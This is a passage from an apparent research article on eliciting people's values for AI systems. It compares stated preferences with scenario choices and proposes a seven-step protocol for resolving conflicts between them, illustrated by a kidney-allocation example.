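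The preference also faded when people chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the advice first, and no type of advisor was clearly ahead. The largest change was in how often people declined all three advisors, which rose from 12% of choices when the advisor would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks involved different situations, but the figures for consulting and acting come from the same six tasks. Park and colleagues conclude that sharing a person's values doesn't give an AI system permission to act for them.

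Predicting a person's choices correctly is therefore not enough to elicit their values, because a system might do so while relying on reasons that will fail in the next situation, as with the family doctors. People's reasons are also worth collecting because they show which changes in the facts would change the decision.

### A protocol for using both measures

The following procedure collects stated preferences and scenario responses from the same people and lets them resolve any conflicts between the two. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each step addresses a problem that has come up in the research.

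1. Collect realistic examples of the decisions the system will face. Note which considerations vary between them and by how much.
2. Ask people how much each consideration should count in decisions of this kind, and tell them how widely it varies. Let them say that something should not count at all, and ask for exceptions.
3. Present scenarios in which the considerations vary independently. Offer "equally good" and "I can't decide" as separate answers. Randomise the order, and repeat some of the scenarios on another day.
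4. Estimate each person's weights from most of their choices and keep the rest for testing. Compare how well those remaining choices fit the person's statements, their estimated weights and the average person's weights.
5. Look for conflicts that are too large to be explained by noise, and show each person their own, together with the cases that produced them.
6. Let the person change the statement, change the verdicts, add an exception or leave the conflict unresolved. Ask for a reason.
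7. A week or more later, test the revised answers on new scenarios.

Suppose Nadia, a participant helping a hospital decide how to allocate kidneys, says that a patient's past drinking should not count. In her choices, however, each extra year of life adds 0.1 to the log-odds of choosing a patient, and a history of heavy drinking subtracts 0.8. She therefore counts heavy drinking against a patient as much as eight fewer years of life. The 95% interval for the 0.8 runs from about 0.3 to 1.3, so her choices probably do conflict with her stated view.

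The researcher shows Nadia several pairs in which she chose the patient who hadn't been a heavy drinker, though the other would have lived longer. She could respond in at least four ways:

- She says she was being unfair and wants the system to ignore drinking. Her statement stands.
- She says that she does think drinking should count and had been reluctant to admit it. Her choices stand.
- She says she assumed that a heavy drinker would damage the new kidney. Her concern is then about how long the transplant will last, and the scenario should have said that the estimated years of life already allowed for this.
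- She says she can see both sides and doesn't know. The system should record that, not an average of her two answers.

If the hospital had used only her statements or only her choices, it could not have told these situations apart.

The way a researcher presents a conflict between a person's statement and their choices can influence how the person resolves it. Half of the participants should see their statement first and half their choices first, to test whether the order affects how they resolve the conflict. The wording should not suggest that either answer is a mistake or that people ought to be consistent. A comparison group that reconsiders its answers without seeing any conflicts would also help, since people might change their minds on a second look anyway.

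Researchers should keep people's original answers before showing them where their stated values conflict with their choices. After seeing these conflicts, many people will revise their statements to match their choices, and the correlation will rise even if they understand their values no better than before. Only the first-round correlation compares independent measures. A better test of progress is whether the revised statements predict choices in new scenarios more accurately than the original ones did.

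Some conflicts will remain, and the designers should decide in advance how the system will handle them. An assistant that acts for one person can ask that person when a conflict comes up. A hospital allocating kidneys can't ask the public about each case, so it might leave conflicts to a committee or use a tie-breaking rule that people have approved separately, such as time on the waiting list.
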